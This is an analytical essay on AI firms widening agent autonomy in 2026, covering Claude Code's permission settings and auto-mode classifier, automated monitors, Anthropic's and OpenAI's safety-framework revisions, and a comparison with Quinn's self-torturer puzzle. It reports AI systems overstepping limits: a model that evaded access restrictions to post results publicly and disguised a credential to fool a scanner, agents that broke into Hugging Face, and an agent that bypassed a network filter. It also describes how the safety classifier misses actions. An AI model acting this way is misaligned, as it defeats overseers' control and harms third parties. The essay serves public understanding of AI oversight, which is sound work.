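Google reported that AI generated about 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic's share rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the firm's codebase in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Neither firm's figures measure autonomy, because AI can write more of the code while engineers still have to approve it. Google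 said in 2024 that its engineers reviewed and accepted the generated code.

Anthropic's customers have moved less steadily towards handing over whole tasks. In February 2025 the firm found that 43% of the use it studied was automation, in which Claude performs a task directly, and 57% was augmentation, in which a person works on the task with Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). That September, automation made up about 77% of business use (Fortune, 2025). The 43% and 77% figures cover different groups, so they aren't evidence of a rise. Anthropic found that by January 2026 augmentation was again slightly more than half of the use on Claude's website, while automation still dominated among businesses that connected Claude to their own software.

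The most detailed figures on research came from Anthropic in September 2026. The firm sorted its own AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the technology. The levels that matter most are these:

- At level 3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's word for this is that the AI "leads".
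- At level 5, AI finds a problem, develops a solution and puts it to use without any person.

Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the increase came within five months. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* also notes that Anthropic counted none of the work as fully autonomous.

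Anthropic built this index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also vague. If a model goes from doing nearly half of a typical task to a little over half, with slightly looser supervision, a rater may move the task up a level. If many tasks crossed that line at about the same time, a gradual change would look like a jump. The index does show that a large amount of work crossed the line.

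The number of agents makes it hard for people to supervise individual actions. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors screen every action before it happens. That month they examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which people see about 50. A human supervisor at level 4 therefore mostly oversees a task and its results, while software monitors the steps.

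*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even staff outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many have instead started building tools that summarise and monitor the agents' work.

### What Claude Code may do without asking

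Anthropic's product documents for Claude Code record how the firm widened the tool's permissions. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer to carry it out. Anthropic says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

Under the original default, Claude Code asked the user to approve every command and every change to a file. Anthropic called this default safe in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its March 2026 post launching a new setting, but conceded that users could not start a large task and walk away. Users could already tell Claude not to ask again about a particular kind of command, or turn off all approval requests with an option whose name includes the word "dangerously".

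Turning off every request is plainly a jump, and so are some of the rules for particular commands, though they look like small steps. A rule that lets Claude run a code formatter allows one harmless thing, but a rule that lets it run any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Each rule takes up one line in a settings file. By June 2026 about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the requests turned off.

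Auto mode, the new setting, replaced the user's approval with a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Claude may read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check.
2. The classifier examines nearly everything else, including commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.
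3. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude stops and the user decides.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In a second test, on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change history.

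Auto mode can give Claude more or less autonomy, depending on how a user handled permission requests before. It restricts Claude for users who had turned all the requests off, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those who had read each one carefully. Few users seem to have been that careful, since they accepted 93% of the requests in March.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had deliberately chosen another setting kept it. The firm planned to extend the default in late October to most other Claude apps on the same plans.

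| When | What changed | Who checks a command before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | Claude asks about every command and file change | The user |
| Whenever a user chooses | The user stops the requests for one kind of command | Nobody, for that kind |
| Whenever a user chooses | The user stops all the requests | Nobody |
| March 2026 | Auto mode becomes available to some customers | A classifier |
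| August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code | A classifier, unless the user opts out |
| October 2026 | Anthropic extends the default to most Claude apps | A classifier, unless the user opts out |

The August step added no new ability or setting. Hightower (2026), in a developer newsletter, calls the product change small but points out that the person who used to click "approve" is no longer involved. I consider it a jump in autonomy for the many users who never choose a setting, because it removed the last point at which a person looked at each command.

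Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people were approving 97% of requests by then.

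The experiment is good evidence that a tired person clicking through requests is a poor safeguard. But the testers were working on a practice project and may have taken less care than they would with their own files. Anthropic also reports serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, against 2.4% of those with auto mode. People chose which setting to use, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both comparisons measure auto mode against what the average user was already doing, so they don't establish how much unsupervised work would be acceptable in itself. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

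Some customers now leave Claude to work overnight. At the robotics firm Nuro, agents try to improve its systems' scores while the staff are away, and engineers review the finished changes in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a developer whose unattended jobs compile his daily notes. People now check the completed work instead of each command.

### What the firms gained

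Each extension of autonomy has brought some benefit to the people who made it. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The firm doesn't claim to have assigned the setting at random, and early adopters may have been more productive anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The firm was also closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts.

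Revenue has grown at the same time. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading AI firms' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He attributes the recent acceleration to Anthropic and thinks its growth may slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, and it had listed its shares by December. Wider permissions can't explain all of this growth, because the models also became more capable and attracted new customers.

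Developers' output is easier to measure than its value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Much of the extra code therefore never reached users.

Faster coding might help less than expected because developers also do other work. If a developer spends half her time writing code and half on tasks such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, even instantaneous coding would let her finish at most twice as many projects. Anthropic has run into this limit, and code review is now the slowest part of its process. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, makes a related point about the eightfold figure: if the other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise total code output only by a limited amount. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers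 are now writing a lot of code that they would not previously have thought worth writing.

Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

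After working inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated in November that the firm was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

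Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details would help other firms go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the firm's research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. A doubling would be far less than a twelvefold gain, but still very large for a firm whose American rivals are only months ahead or behind.

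### A permission withdrawn and restored

OpenAI has taken at least one such step back. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model that the firm had designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of its staff access and monitored what happened.

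Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but it got round the restrictions on outside access and posted them publicly. In another, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The firm concludes that "each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence can produce" a result nobody would approve. A safeguard that examines one action at a time can miss this.

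OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which it had done badly. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can halt it until the user has looked at what happened. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with these safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the firm judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards, although that is a short time to look for rare failures.

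Withdrawing access did not undo everything the model had done. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other people had already seen the method in it and used it in their own work. When OpenAI brought the model back, it increased supervision instead of returning to the previous setting.

According to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, OpenAI, Google and Meta have disclosed since July that models under test took actions their developers had not foreseen or had forbidden, and that some got into outside websites. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In September OpenAI promised regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models and published six. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the firm would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety, and said that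 no incident at the company had prompted the decision.

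## 2023 to 2026: limits AI firms set in advance, and what became of them

While AI firms were letting their systems do more unsupervised, they were also publishing safety frameworks, which are rules about when they would hold back. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Most of the limits in these frameworks concern what a model can do, and only a few concern AI autonomy directly. These limits are still the industry's closest equivalent to Quinn's stopping point, because a firm chooses them before it is tempted to go further. But unlike the self-torturer at 300, a firm may go past its limit once it has the right safeguards.

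### How a safety framework works

In a framework of this kind, the firm names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and promises a safeguard or a halt if a model passes. Anthropic (2023) called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude 2, its best model at the time, was at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or if it succeeded half the time at tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

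Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminal or terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could release the model only if experts had tried to get dangerous help from it and failed. If a model tested at level 3 before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

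Anthropic tried to make its tests give early warning. It tested models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the test is set to trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 would not trigger it, but would be tested again at 396, still well short of 600. Like Quinn's filtered series, this schedule skips the small steps. The margin also puts the stopping point safely below the borderline zone.

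In October 2024 Anthropic removed the margin because the science of testing was too immature to show how large it should be. In March 2025 the firm also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below. It had never described the safeguards for level 4 and above in any detail, so the plan set one definite stopping point and only roughly outlined the later ones.

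Anthropic came close to the definite limit in May 2025. It could no longer show that its newest model was below level 3, so it put the level 3 safeguards in place as a precaution and carried on, as it had intended the policy to work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its own, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers developed its filters against weapons-related requests largely because the policy put pressure on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubts that the filters achieve much. He estimates that about ten hours' work is enough to get round the protections on any model, but admits that he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

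### The pledge to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the firm called this commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic will take by itself from a stricter set that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now says of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares version 3.0 with the first version and with the last one before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

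| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Nothing changes, except in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic uses equally strong interim measures or withdraws the model, and pauses training of models at least as capable | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
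| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its reasons for going on | Anthropic may go on |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. The first promise is hard to trigger while Anthropic's rivals are only months behind, and it lapses if Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.

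Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. It has not weakened any safeguard already in place.

One of the limits Anthropic changed concerns AI autonomy. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the firm had to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 has a single, higher threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled, but it used a later baseline and a narrower measure, so its estimate does not settle whether the firm has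 reached the threshold.

### The firm's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in version 3.0 is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

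In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also left the question open.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
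- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy distorted the firm's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, at great cost and, he thinks, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short. He does not think the firm made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

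People can reinterpret a vague limit as they approach it. Suppose the self-torturer resolves to stop when the pain becomes severe. Each week he would get another $10,000 if he called it moderate, and in borderline cases nobody could prove him wrong. A plan to stop at setting 300 avoids this problem because anyone can read the dial. The limits in Anthropic's policy were descriptions such as "significantly help", and the firm itself decided whether they applied.

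### Whether the plan had anticipated the facts

Quinn's condition, that a reasonable plan still binds unless something unforeseen has happened, gives a different answer for each of Anthropic's reasons.

Anthropic had anticipated competition. In a footnote to its first policy, it excluded other firms' models from its calculation of risk to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In the 2023 article that introduced such policies, METR suggested that a developer might continue if competitors' progress was too dangerous and the developer had tried everything else, provided it said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic included a similar clause in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Under Quinn's condition, competitors' progress was therefore no reason to abandon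 the plan.

The firm's political argument is stronger. Karnofsky recalls that the policy appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, and that anyone extrapolating from 2023 would have expected a very different 2026. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said of himself and his colleagues, "We misjudged what the environment would look like". Quinn's condition allows for unforeseen facts like this one, but it may not explain the decision. Karnofsky says that the poor outlook for regulation was "not a very recent update", and that the revision was mainly meant to correct flaws in the policy's design.

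Anthropic had partly expected the tests to be ambiguous. It wrote in 2023 that nobody could establish an upper limit on a model's abilities and that its tests would need revision. But it had not expected a long period in which it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. This seems to be its strongest claim to have learned something new.

Some people foresaw that certain safeguards would be impossible to put in place. In 2023, Karnofsky thought companies would be unable to protect model weights from state hackers if powerful AI arrived quickly, but he expected them to object to unrealistic targets or eventually to "figure something out". Habryka says that he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that the firm would change its level 4 security rules before it had to meet them, and that they dismissed the idea.

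If the safeguards were never achievable, the plan may not have been reasonable, which is Quinn's other requirement. Habryka takes this view, calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it and wrong to have published it. On his account, Anthropic is like a self-torturer who isn't bound by Quinn's principle because he planned to stop at a setting he could never have held to.

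But Anthropic had made its plan in public, and others had relied on it. Habryka says the firm's employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, an image decision theorists take from Ulysses. When an earlier critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that people used the plan to decide how far to support or trust the company, so it has broken promises even if it was right to change course. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed the exemption. He also notes that hardly anyone, even among those who want Anthropic to pause, thinks it should do so merely because it said it would.

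Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that people should judge a change on its merits. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. This concession matters more than the policy's wording, because advertising a plan as binding brings a firm trust and talented staff that advertising it as provisional would not.

### Two readings of competitors' progress

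On one reading, a competitor's progress changes what stopping would achieve. The self-torturer who stops at 300 is certain to avoid the pain at 1,000, but if Anthropic stopped and others went on, the danger it feared might arrive anyway, and it would have given up its influence for nothing. A plan to stop would then have lost its purpose, and even a resolute person may drop such a plan. Karnofsky goes further and denies that the firms are in a standard coordination problem, in which each would like to slow down if the others did, because he thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

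On the other reading, a competitor's progress is only the firm's equivalent of the self-torturer's $10,000. Everybody knew in 2023 that rivals would keep working and that falling behind would hurt a firm. A limit that lapses whenever rivals keep working restrains a firm only when the firm has little reason to exceed it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had always called the policy empty, asked only that people stop being surprised when such promises fail.

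The timing of the change favours the second reading. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and was posing a serious risk to the world. In version 3.0, Anthropic said the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed the conditions before anything had triggered the old exemption. Karnofsky defends this because he thinks waiting would have looked worse, as though firms could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

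Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have been a convincing signal of danger. But they had always doubted that the firm would pause. They prefer an openly weaker policy to a strict one that the firm would either break or evade by arguing that its contribution to the risk was small. If they are right, Anthropic gave up a limit that it would not have kept, but it may now face less of the pressure that came from having to explain itself.

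### OpenAI's limits in 2026

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework a few months after Anthropic published its first policy. Since a revision in April 2025, the framework has used two main levels. A model that reaches High in an area such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

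In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August it said that it could not rule out Critical for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On September 1 it put Astra at the Critical level, and two days later began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

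OpenAI reached the highest level in its framework about seven months after the one below, and went on to a restricted release. This was consistent with the plan, which required the firm to add safeguards but not to stop. Whether OpenAI kept its promise therefore depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI judges that itself. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show why that judgement matters. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier model was 6.3%.

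OpenAI also stopped work several times after incidents. In July, during a cybersecurity test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

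Quinn's condition supports these pauses. OpenAI was like a wearer who finds the pain at 200 worse than he expected. But the condition for restarting is much weaker than the reason for stopping, because it depends on whether the firm is "confident", as judged by people who want to resume.

OpenAI's clearest refusal of a further step came at the end of September. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the firm had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI apparently judged the model unfit regardless of how much it improved on its predecessor, which is the kind of categorical appraisal that Andreou recommends. It did so when the release was only weeks away and rivals were launching models.

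Anthropic also halted some work in 2026, after it had dropped its pledge. In August it stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in November it announced the delay in training its next model. No threshold in its policy triggered these decisions. The pledge never led to a pause while it was in force. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that it would, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% by April 2026. This suggests that firms stop more readily for something that has just gone wrong than for a limit they set years earlier, though the incidents of 2026 were also more alarming than any before them. The pledge did help to produce the level 3 safeguards.

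### Making a limit hold

A firm can release itself from a promise it made to itself. Anthropic's board may change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, and the firm must publish the change by the date it takes effect. Even so, version 3.0 appeared a year after Karnofsky began pressing for it. Revisions have since come faster, and the changelog in version 3.4 lists four between April 2 and July 8, 2026, though frequent revision need not mean looser limits. The firm now relies more on the risk of public embarrassment. It publishes safety goals and reports on its progress, and it expects staff to work harder on targets they can reach. Karnofsky compares this with a runner who does better by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

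Outside evaluators can make embarrassment more likely for a firm. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must let an independent reviewer see a nearly complete copy of its risk report and publish an opinion, but only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public copy leaves out important information. Williams and Freund object that in other cases the firm assesses itself. Karnofsky wants regular reviews but says suitable reviewers are scarce, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading firms. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These evaluators can report that a firm has passed a limit, as METR could after its weeks inside Anthropic, but they can't make the firm stop.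 Anthropic also removed much of METR's evidence before publication.

The evaluators were the first of three steps proposed in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed by industry coordination on the pace of progress and cooperation between countries. An agreement among firms would answer the argument that stopping alone is pointless, but it needs more than conditional promises. Suppose two firms each promise to adopt strict safeguards if they have strong evidence that the other has done so. Both keep their promises if both adopt the safeguards, but also if neither does, because then neither has the evidence. Anthropic's new commitments have this form. To reach the better outcome, one firm has to go first, or both have to move together and be able to check on each other. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know how well its competitors are protecting their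 models, and describes the commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, in which they accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the agreement is voluntary and has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". It covers how each firm supervises itself and does not set a capability level at which all of them would stop.

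Law is the only one of these devices that a firm can't revise when the limit becomes inconvenient. Like a contract that makes the self-torturer forfeit his winnings at 301, it changes the consequences of going on, so nobody has to be resolute. It could also bind competitors at the same time. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its own policy helped inspire these rules. Karnofsky doubts that any government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions, and he has found that policymakers much prefer to require what firms already do. A firm that weakens its voluntary limits may therefore also weaken eventual legal requirements. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own argument commits it to campaigning harder for regulation than it has. OpenAI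 called for mandatory national rules on September 9, but Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

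## Whether firms extending AI autonomy are in the self-torturer's position

Philosophers have used Quinn's puzzle to explain disasters that build up slowly, mainly environmental ones. In *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005), Andreou argued that a group can ruin its surroundings even when its members have no conflict with one another. If each act of pollution does negligible harm, a "unified collective" with understandable but intransitive preferences can keep polluting, just as the self-torturer keeps turning the dial. Elson applied the puzzle to governments in the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026). A slightly higher tax on flights would put some people out of work and make a negligible difference to the climate, so a government that considers the tax in isolation has good reason to drop it. He advises people and governments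 to stick to an agreed target such as 2°C, although a slightly different number would have been as reasonable.

No published work seems to apply the puzzle to AI firms, so the comparison here is untested. An AI firm is rather like Andreou's collective, since a board and a chief executive can decide for the whole organisation. But the self-torturer's position depends on six conditions: he can't notice the harm a single step does, every step pays him, he can't go back, he bears the harm as well as the gain, he knows from trials how bad the end is, and the harm grows gradually. AI firms meet some of these conditions much better than others.

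### Small steps and steady rewards

The self-torturer knows exactly which setting he is on but can't notice the extra pain from each step. A firm extending AI autonomy is in a similar position if it can't notice the extra danger. Anthropic's changes to what Claude Code may do were easy to notice, since the firm announced the main ones in dated posts and some were plainly jumps, but that doesn't show whether it could notice the extra danger.

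A firm has better measuring tools than the self-torturer. Anthropic counts how often its classifier misses an action that went beyond the user's wishes, much as Arntzenius and McCarthy had the self-torturer count his own reports of pain. The classifier missed nine of 52 such actions, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If the next version missed 20%, a test of this size would probably not detect the increase. By the usual statistical standards, Anthropic would need about 2,600 cases for each version to tell 17% from 20%.

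The people who supervise AI systems also notice less as their work increases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that overseers who get too many verification requests may start approving them by habit, and suggests adding some friction to make them think. Anthropic's paid testers did this, catching far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A firm may therefore become less able to notice harm as it extends autonomy, whereas Quinn's wearer feels pain as sharply at setting 900 as at setting 9.

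The rewards fit the puzzle less well. The self-torturer's payment for each step never falls, but a firm may gain less each time it widens its agents' permissions. Code review is already the slowest part of Anthropic's process, and giving agents more freedom won't help much if people can't check the results.

A firm's reward also depends on the harm, because customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits. The self-torturer, by contrast, is paid the same however much pain he is in. OpenAI lost the use of its long-running model while it built new safeguards, and it gave up an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Where harm quickly reduces a firm's sales, the firm has a commercial reason to stop, and there may well be a best stopping point of the kind Elson and Chappell describe. The comparison with the self-torturer works better for harm that arrives years later or falls on people who aren't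 customers.

Tenenbaum and Raffman stipulate that their self-torturer has no relevant preferences beyond those about pain and money. A firm has many others. It may want to keep its staff, impress regulators or influence how the industry develops, and any of these aims could make an otherwise profitable step unattractive.

### Turning back

The clearest difference between the two cases is that firms can reduce an AI's autonomy after extending it, whereas Quinn's self-torturer can never turn the dial down. OpenAI withdrew access to its model, and any Claude Code user can go back to approving every command.

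The ability to withdraw permissions only partly distinguishes firms from the self-torturer, because withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what happened while it was in force. Other people had already used the method in the post that OpenAI's model published. Firms might also become less able to withdraw permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates ordinary delegation from an existential loss of control, in which people lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lose any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not qualify. By this standard, the permissions that firms have described so far are reversible.

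Firms may become less able to reverse extensions of AI autonomy. Employees at Anthropic already can't read everything their agents produce. If the firm went back to approving every command, it would have to accept much lower output or hire many more reviewers, and customers who had built overnight work on its agents would have to reorganise. Instead of Quinn's one-way dial, a better analogy might be a dial that is easy to turn back at low settings and harder to turn back at high ones. A firm could measure how hard it would be to go back by working under last year's permissions for a week and seeing what work stopped.

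### Who bears the harm, and what anyone knows about the end

The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, but when a firm extends AI autonomy, the harm can fall on others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was another company. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The firm's staff and shareholders would be among them, but they would bear only a small part of it.

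When a firm profits from extending AI autonomy and other people bear the harm, it is closer to the operator in Elga's example, who is paid to turn up another person's dial, than to the self-torturer. Quinn's reasoning doesn't excuse the operator, because the victim gets none of the money. The operator has to consider what he owes the victim, a question Quinn avoided by giving one man both the gain and the harm.

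Firms also share control over AI autonomy with their users. Anthropic sets the default for Claude Code, but each user can change it, and some turn off every request for approval. Users therefore chose some of the increase in autonomy themselves, although the firm had provided the option.

Quinn's self-torturer knows what the highest setting is like because he has tried it. Firms can learn how a system behaves from tests such as the AI Security Institute's simulations with Astra, but they can't learn from them what it would be like for a company or a country to depend on systems that nobody can supervise. A trial can also do real damage, as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in did.

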